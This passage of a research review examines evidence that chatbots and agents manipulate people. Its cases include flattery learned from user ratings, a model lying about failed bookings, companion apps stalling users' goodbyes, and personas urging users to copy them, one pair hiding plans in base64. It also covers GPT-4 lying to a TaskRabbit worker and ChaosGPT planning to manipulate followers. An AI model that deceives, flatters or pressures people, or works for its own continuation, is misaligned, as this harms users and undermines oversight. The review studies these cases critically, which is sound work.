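| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Play down the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
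| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly learned to endorse what users already wanted or believed. The advice setting, which the researchers call unrealistic, comes closer to steering, because its users began undecided and the model scored better by changing what they did.

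At first, every simulated user would reward harmful replies. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice and only a minority were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice.

The chatbot could tell gameable users from the others because each conversation came with background about the user, which implied that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the background gave no hint of gullibility. Apparently the model can use any trait that correlates with a person's ratings, and a commercial chatbot that stores past conversations has many to draw on. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information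 about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too much. A developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the remedy had worked. Even without the added safety examples, the tests often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

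The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad examples, but a model trained on the remaining borderline ones still wrote clearly harmful replies.

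Simulated users gave all the ratings, and Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that determined what those users would approve of, so they built the reward for harmful replies into the experiment. They answer this objection by arguing that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn the behaviour, and that all users share some weaknesses, since nobody can see that a hidden booking tool has failed. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how many real users reward harmful replies, or whether their ratings are frequent and consistent enough for a model to learn from.

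### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attempt by Meta with real users. Users of its chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to leave a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a small model on a million examples to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards in training a larger chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety.

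In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than a version trained without this reward. At the usual rate, that is about one extra heart in every 3,600 messages. Its tone became more "positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers pushed the reward too far, the model began ending its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so training reinforced this easy way of producing a warm ending.

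This is much milder than anything in the simulations, but it shows that even very sparse ratings can change how a chatbot behaves. Meta chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Rewarding approval therefore also indirectly rewarded bringing people back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

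OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

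A hypothetical example shows how a modest addition can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 0.3 higher. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the flattering reply scores higher overall when 0.3*w* > 0.1(1 − *w*), or when *w* is more than a quarter. Below that share, the honest reply still scores higher, so the new signal would seem to do no harm.

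OpenAI's tests missed the problem. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, but OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to earn good ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

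The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This might well discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But as with social media feeds, training for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for making people dependent on it. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

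These statements are the best evidence that training on approval has affected a major product, but they are a company's account of its own mistake. They include no comparison between models trained with and without the new signal, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the chatbot's reply.

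On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness companion, produced no manipulative replies.

To measure the effects, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered either politely or with one of five manipulative messages based on those from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

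| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages people then sent | Seconds they stayed | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to tell | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that it is too early to leave | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
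| Claim to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

People stayed after the hint because they were curious, while the other messages made them angry enough to write back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The hint is probably the most attractive tactic for a company, since it kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit.

The times are short, though, and the experiment may overstate how well the tactics work. The researchers told people when to say goodbye, so many of them may not have wanted to leave. Someone who hears "before you go, I want to say one more thing" will also naturally ask what it is. A single conversation can't show whether such messages keep a lonely person up for another hour, night after night, which is a more important question.

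It is also unclear where the tactics came from. A company could have instructed its chatbots to keep users from leaving. Training that rewarded long conversations could have produced the tactics even if nobody had thought of them. Or the models could be imitating people. Language models learn from a lot of fiction and role-play in which lovers beg each other to stay, and one of the replies, in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm, reads like a line from such a scene.

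De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. They take the absence of manipulation on Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter, but this is weak evidence because Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways. On three of the apps, the researchers chose from popular characters shown on the screen, so popularity may also partly explain the manipulation. If clingy characters keep people talking, they may become popular and be shown to more people, even if nobody designed or trained them to cling.

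A company could narrow down the cause by running the same character on versions of its model from before and after any training on engagement. If only the later version discouraged users from leaving, the training would be the cause. If both did, the company could remove the character's written instructions and see whether the behaviour stopped.

### Measuring flattery and its effects

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

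In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and were more likely to want to use it again. Training a chatbot on these preferences would reward flattery.

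The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to none at all, so it cannot show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that decided without a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than their counterparts who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

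This is probably because the chatbot also gave people information they lacked, and because they partly took its bias into account. The same may not be true of quarrels, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether people want flattery, but they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed a more sycophantic chatbot less, and considered it less useful, than one about as flattering as the average product. Cheng and colleagues compared that average level with outright disapproval. People may like roughly as much flattery as they already get. If so, training on approval would keep chatbots flattering without making them more so. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in flattery across 102 other models.

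Trials of chatbots have rarely examined the conversations themselves, as *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) points out. The largest source of evidence on everyday use is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's own value judgements or lead them to act against their values.

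A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude validated what a user already suspected. Some users took its agreement as proof that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and returned with larger claims. These figures describe potential harm, since the researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards.

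The researchers also found that user-rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when people had visibly adopted value judgements that were not their own or acted against their values, and in those conversations they often expressed regret. Approval is therefore a poor guide to harms that people do not notice, and a company that trained a chatbot directly on approval would be rewarding some of those harms.

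Companies usually train on more than users' approval alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had Claude generate 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out risky answers. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest had little effect on how common risky answers were, whereas choosing by users' ratings might have made them more common.

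### An end or a habit

Whether approval became an end for these systems depends on whether "system" means the training process or the finished model. The training process passes the causal test, because when the filter in the booking experiment made lying useless, training produced another way to win approval. But the researchers had set approval as the target, just as OpenAI and Meta chose to reward it in their products. Nobody asked for the manipulation, but it served an end that people had chosen.

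The finished models seem to act more out of habit. A chatbot that signs off with love in reply after reply is repeating a phrase that was rewarded in training. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o worked out what would win over each user. The model that singled out 2 per cent of users is harder to explain this way, but it may have been following a learned rule, such as encouraging anyone whose background sounds dependent, without regard to the rating that would follow.

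Williams and colleagues looked for signs of a plan by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the facts, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. This looks more like rationalizing a learned habit than planning to collect ratings. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

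A more direct test would be to tell the finished model that the rating buttons are reversed, so that every thumbs-up now counts against it. A model that pursued ratings would start to annoy people, while one that had only learned a habit of pleasing them would keep doing so.

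## 2025 to 2026: chatbot personas that got users to spread them

Training on approval helps to explain why GPT-4o agreed with people so readily. In the spring of 2025, some of its users also began to post its writings on Reddit from their own accounts, share prompts that made other people's chatbots talk in the same way, and argue that it deserved rights. In these cases the chatbot was playing a persona, a stable character with its own name, voice and apparent interests. If such a persona was trying to keep itself going without being asked, it was recruiting people for an end of its own. But the same events could have happened without the persona pursuing anything.

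### Lopez's study

Most of the evidence comes from Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post of that September on the online forum LessWrong. Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were getting people to do in cases of "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that build up over long conversations with a chatbot. She read through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, and recorded 115 cases. She used no AI to do this, in case it distorted the results. The cases tended to go through these stages:

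1. A user reports that a chatbot, nearly always GPT-4o, has "awakened" as an entity with a name.
2. The two post together. The user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience and adds a long statement that it has written. The user's earlier interests fade from the account, and soon the chatbot is writing most of the posts. Users call such a pair a "dyad".
3. The pair starts a project. Some spread "seeds", short prompts that evoke similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some write "spores", descriptions of one persona that are detailed enough to revive it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Others found a forum, write manifestos or campaign for AI rights.
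4. In some cases the user stops writing altogether and only copies messages back and forth between the persona and other people's personas.
5. Something breaks the spell, often a lie too blatant to believe.

The personas were surprisingly similar. They wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, used alchemical symbols, and described an "ache" at having no memory between conversations. The stated purpose of many of the manifestos was to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

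Lopez guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases, but was not at all confident. Even 10,000 would be only about one in 80,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT at the time. Few of her cases involved psychosis. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. Pollak (2026), who has worked on AI-associated delusions, thinks that a far larger group has had something more like a revelation or a spiritual experience. Many of the people Lopez describes seem to belong to that group.

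Her method can show that such cases exist, but it provides little evidence of how common any part of the pattern is. She looked for accounts that fitted, had no sample of ordinary ChatGPT users to compare them with, and found few full transcripts. She also acknowledges that she arranged the stages month by month partly to tell the story. In the post she calls the project "a very consistent development", but her follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), reports it in about 30 per cent of cases. If that is a share of the same 115 cases, about 35 people started one. When a reader questioned her claim that most cases harmed the user, Lopez edited the post and replied that she might have overstated it, but *Parasitic AI* again states that most seem harmful.

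She lists three apparent risk factors: psychedelics or heavy cannabis use; mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury; and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. To her surprise, sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to matter. These are only impressions, because she had no comparison group. For example, people who post on forums about AI sentience may be unusually interested in mysticism whether or not they have such a persona.

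### Why the spring of 2025

Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden rise at the start of April. Many people blamed the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew at the end of that month, but that update came about three weeks after the rise began. Lopez suspects an earlier update, of 27 March. Users partly credited ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which helped a persona to persist. OpenAI introduced that feature on 10 April, also too late to have started the rise unless the company had already been testing it widely.

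These dates depend on when people posted. Some users said their persona had emerged over a few days, which is barely compatible with an update on 27 March. If most users had talked to their persona for weeks before telling anyone, the cause must have come before that update.

GPT-4o seems to have been unusual. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, research assistants noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told one simulated user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 avoided such claims and calmed the user's more delusional impulses.

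GPT-5 could still adopt this kind of persona if prompted. Lopez tried a few seeds on it, and they worked about half the time. This was a rough test, since she gave no count, judged the replies herself and did not try other mystical prompts for comparison. One of her readers came closer to such a comparison by giving two other models the output of a program that strings together New Age phrases at random. Both replied in the same mystical style. Scrambled passages from two occult books did not have this effect, perhaps because they made too little sense. If almost any coherent mystical text works, a seed carries very little information and only triggers something the model already tends to do. Another reader compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could.

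### Three explanations

Lopez distinguishes two kinds of parasite. An *agentic* parasite would use people deliberately. An *emergent* one would only have habits that happen to spread it, as a tapeworm does. She thinks most cases are probably emergent, though she finds many that look like the deliberate work of an agent. Several critics think that the users were the ones driving events. The three explanations lead one to expect different things:

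| Explanation | In the chat logs | If the user says the persona is already safely stored | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persona pursues its own continuation | It raises copying first, and tries another approach if the user refuses | It loses interest in being copied | Its methods improve as models become more capable |
| Personas that happen to get copied become common | Most never ask, and those that do often trace back to a widely shared prompt | It carries on asking | Seeds get better at spreading and split into varieties |
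| Users drive the process | The user asks how to save or share the persona | The user decides what happens | Activity follows what users believe and need, on any model |

The system would have an end of its own only if the first explanation were true. Different explanations can also be true of different cases, or of different stages of one case.

### Whether the persona pursues its continuation

The best evidence that the personas had a purpose is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things. They often seem to have done so independently, since some were upset to find that others had "stolen" the insights they had reached with their own chatbot. Most of those who started projects did not seem to Lopez like people inclined to start them. When a persona moved to another company's model, the chatbot often appeared to have suggested the move.

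In one case, two personas held a conversation through their users' Reddit accounts. Partway through, they switched to base64, a standard encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules of conduct, including a ban on lethal force, and a later plan for spreading. The plan called for three posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two articles a week, and it included roles for human helpers.

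It reads like a recruitment drive, but base64 kept it poorly hidden, because anyone who recognises the encoding can decode it in seconds. One reader of Lopez's post pointed out that a model able to write software could easily have set up a properly encrypted channel between the users' browsers. Lopez also hadn't seen a chatbot advise its user to run the persona on a privately hosted model, which would have protected it from being withdrawn. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction about machines that conspire, and a model playing such a machine would write plans like these without trying to carry them out.

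Some personas also gave up easily. One user had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged its claims. When the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, it answered, "We thought that's what you wanted." Lopez warns that this confession may itself have been an attempt to please, but a persona trying to survive probably would not have made it. Lopez thought the few personas that rejected the spiral ideas were copying their users' opinions, which also looks more like agreeableness than a fixed aim.

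The similarity between personas also has a simpler explanation. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical essay by a pseudonymous writer, argues that agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because chatbots learned from largely the same text and their users then read each other's posts. Commenters on Lopez's post gave examples of the same tendency in quite different settings. One had played a game of "write the best sentence you can" with many models and kept getting abandoned lighthouses and frustrated cartographers. Another had posted similar musings on machine self-awareness from the model Llama 2 in September 2023, long before the forums existed. Anthropic had also found that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, drifted towards spirituality and exchanged spiral emojis. These examples suggest that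 the themes come from how language models are trained, although nobody has a good explanation for why spirals in particular appear.

The essay also disputes Lopez's view that the persona is the agent and the model is only what it runs on. GPT-4o started the great majority of cases, while other models could continue a persona but seldom started one, so this difference comes from the model, however one views the personas. The essay proposes asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats. A more expensive experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the spiral posts. If both wrote about the "ache", copying from the forums could not explain it.

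### Selection without intention

Copying can make a kind of persona common even if no persona has a goal. If ten out of 1,000 personas happen to tell their users to share a seed, and those ten double in number each month while the other 990 stay as they are, there will be 320 after five months, and their share will have risen from 1 per cent to 24. An observer who arrived then would find many personas that urge people to spread them, and might well conclude that personas want to spread.

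*Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's cases, argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind, or even express real distress, because kindness or distress gets the pattern copied. Asking a persona about its intentions would then reveal little about what the pattern does to people.

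The essay also predicts how harmful different varieties will become. A persona that lives in one long private relationship needs a user who is well enough to keep talking, so selection should favour mild ones. A persona that spreads through public posts needs its user only until the posts are up, and one that spreads through training data does not need the user to stay well at all. The essay expects these varieties to become more distinct, and spirals and alchemical symbols to give way to other styles. It predicts that requests for continuity and AI rights will persist because they help personas spread, and that subtler personas will appear within months if AI companies start to suppress the current ones.

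Unusually for this subject, the essay states what would count against its argument. If the personas still had much the same style and sort of user in late 2026, selection could not have been strong. Late 2026 has come, but checking the prediction requires comparing dated seeds from many forums, and neither Lopez nor her critics have published such a collection. Slow copying among a few thousand people might also leave too few generations for distinct varieties to emerge.

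Selection of this kind can work in the laboratory. *Mind Viruses* (2026) sent four messages, each asking to be copied, along chains of up to twenty AI agents. The agents sometimes altered a message, and only versions that the next agent accepted continued down the chain. In later tests, the evolved messages could spread better than before. The researchers had deleted the agents' other files so that each message had only one route, a setup the paper calls very artificial. The experiment involved no people.

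A persona can also spread unintentionally through training data. Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, became so famous that later models learned about it from what people wrote. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects 4,536 texts from twelve models, including some from companies with no connection to the original. One method of evoking the persona was simply to tell a model that it was Sydney and let it draw on what it had learned in training.

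One objection in the comments on *Persona Parasitology* is that nothing here evolves in Darwin's sense, because companies train models and then copy them without errors. This is true of the models, but the essay is about text, which users do copy and alter. A more serious objection is that GPT-4o had learned that vaguely spiritual talk pleases a certain kind of user, and that the seeds and coded messages were incidental. If so, personas would appear wherever the model was in use, whether or not anyone copied them.

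The two accounts differ in what should happen when GPT-4o is withdrawn. Suppose GPT-4o starts 100 personas a month unaided, and each persona leads to an average of 0.2 more the next month. The total settles at 125 a month, of which 25 come from copying. Without GPT-4o, the monthly total falls to 25, then 5, then 1. If each persona led to 1.2 more instead, the total would keep growing on other models.

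OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and when Lopez revisited her cases in December, only about half were still active. The moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI had the impression that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Lopez also found that many of the personas' own forums had about ten subscribers and that only the founder posted. This suggests that copying was too weak to sustain the phenomenon.

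But the evidence is poor. Following old accounts shows how long people stay interested but misses new cases. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, so most of the decline happened while many people could still use it. Some users may have lost interest.

### What the users were doing

A commenter who writes as nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had described the texts closely but barely described the people. The commenter argued that someone who believed a sentient being was in desperate trouble would naturally post strange messages if it seemed to help, which might be misguided altruism but would not be much like parasitism. Nostalgebraist compared her approach to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as a text that infects people and never mentions what Christians believe.

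Lopez agreed that many of the users acted from altruism or curiosity, but answered that their motives don't show what the persona is. She compared them to an ant with a fungus in its brain, which might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She also thought that the chatbot had given many users a sense of their own importance, and that they were acting on it. Other commenters thought the chatbot had only strengthened a sense of importance that was already there, since delusions of a great personal mission are common in mania and schizophrenia.

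Judging this requires records of who suggested what, and the few that exist show both users and chatbots taking the lead. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot said that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The user had the idea, and the chatbot's praise gave them a reason to continue. Another user showed a chatbot articles and other people's accounts that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

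A reader of Lopez's post gave a similarly mixed account of going through such an episode from April to late June 2025. They had been feeding transcripts from one model to another, and because whole transcripts took up too much space, they asked the AI to condense its personality into a short text. The result was very like a spore. Around then they almost stopped eating and sleeping, and they felt no pain when they broke an arm skateboarding. They later accepted another reader's suggestion that this state closely resembled mania.

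These users made the first move towards copying, as the third explanation predicts, but three or four conversations cannot show what usually happens. A better study would take complete logs from a random sample of users, mark who first raised copying, and compare what different models did in similar conversations. Only AI companies have such a sample. An experiment that gave people these personas would be hard to justify, and proper warnings would probably put off or protect the people it needed to study, according to a comment under Lopez's post.

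### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The biggest thing users did for a chatbot was keep it in service. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The protests seem to have kept GPT-4o available for roughly six more months.

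Lopez suspected that GPT-4o played a part in the campaign for its return. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that many of the messages asking for it back were "clearly written by 4o" and that this was becoming "a bit hair raising". But people who use a chatbot for all their writing would probably use it for these messages too. Showing that GPT-4o recruited them would require conversations in which it proposed the campaign or kept steering people back to it.

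The campaigners had various reasons of their own. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them (27 per cent). Other posts were about work. Some people had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building routines around it, then lost it without warning.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40 per cent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model:

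| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |

A post could count towards two reasons. In posts that made a demand, users more often asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46 per cent) than asked for continued access (42 per cent). About 12 per cent of these posts concerned the rights or welfare of people or AI, and the ones about AI sound most like Lopez's personas.

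*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the campaign was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement of what the new model could do. That fits some of the posts but leaves out much of what people said. Both analyses measured only what people said, and both cover people who had chosen to speak out. The average account in Wu's collection posted about ten times. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. A person who reclassified 200 of them agreed only moderately well with a panel of five models on most of the reasons.

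Selection could also act on whole models, without any intention on their part. A model that people grow fond of is harder to retire than one they merely find useful, so it stays in service longer, even if its replies contain no requests. Lopez also worries that future models will be trained on accounts of the campaign and learn that it worked.

Some supporters still want GPT-4o preserved. In October 2026 one of them proposed that OpenAI publish an archive of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but this access will end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If new spiral personas keep appearing on other companies' models after that, without users bringing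 over old ones, GPT-4o cannot have been the only source.

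## 2023 to 2026: AI agents that hire, persuade or pressure people

The users who spread GPT-4o's personas did so unpaid, from their own accounts. From 2023, AI agents also approached people directly, sometimes offering money. In the best-documented cases, a person had set or at least approved the agent's goal, and the agent worked out some of the steps itself. None of these cases clearly shows an agent recruiting people for a goal that nobody gave it. But in two of them, an agent lied to or attacked someone, apparently without being told to.

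### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The model had lied to the worker about why it needed help, so the worker sounded like the unwitting helper in Yudkowsky's scenario.

ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had run the test. The transcript in *The TaskRabbit example* shows that its researchers had arranged much of it. They told GPT-4 in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid service that solves them, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what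 appeared on the screen.

GPT-4 wrote an advert offering $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and wrote that it could give the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted this and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got the answer.

A second puzzle followed, and the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker sent the second answer five minutes later, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

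The researchers therefore chose the goal, the plan of hiring someone and, at the decisive moment, whom to ask. The essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* complains that most people have heard only sensational accounts of a lying AI that manipulated a worker. This criticism is fair for any account that leaves out the prompt and the hint. It applies less to reports of the lie itself, because nobody wrote the lie for the model, although the false name may have suggested that it should pass as human.

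*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the model from its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions, and from the person or institution that delegates a goal to it. In the CAPTCHA test, a researcher did part of the harness's work. ARC Evals later stopped helping agents that got stuck. Zhu and Cai also note that a single success shows that something is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work.

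### ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal

In the spring of 2023, a user gave an agent called ChaosGPT several goals, including destroying humanity, and set it to run continuously. According to Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, the agent searched the web for nuclear weapons and tried unsuccessfully to pass some work to another agent. It then reasoned that it lacked the power and resources to destroy humanity but could start manipulating people with what it had. It planned to study the replies to its tweets, research manipulation techniques and win supporters.

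About 10,000 people followed ChaosGPT's Twitter account, and more of them mocked it than praised it. Harrison Dupré doesn't mention anyone doing anything else for it. Bostrom had expected a machine without a body to turn to people for help, and ChaosGPT's reasoning looks similar. But its user had in effect asked it to be a villain, and the model may have been playing that role.

The developer Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, from a project in which two AI systems talked to each other endlessly about existence. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen talked with it and gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, the account also suggested launching a digital coin that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Users then interacted with it more in the hope of qualifying.

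An anonymous developer then created a coin called GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, put the coin's total value at $300 million by late October. That figure is the price of one coin times the number of coins, so buyers may have paid far less in total. Blockworks reported in *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* that the account's own wallet held more than $500,000.

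It is harder to say who set the goal here than with ChaosGPT. Ayrey described himself as "not a crypto person at all" and seemed surprised by what his experiment had led to. If nobody had asked the account to raise money, people were giving money and attention to something no person had planned. But the donor and the buyers had their own reasons. Andreessen was curious, and people who buy such coins generally hope to sell them for more. According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey also said that he managed the wallet, so the account could not spend the money without him.

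One proposal for a coin and one endorsement do not show that Truth Terminal was persistently pursuing money. To find out, someone would have to read everything the model wrote, including anything its operators held back, and check whether it kept bringing up money when the conversation gave it no reason to.

### A gathering in Dolores Park

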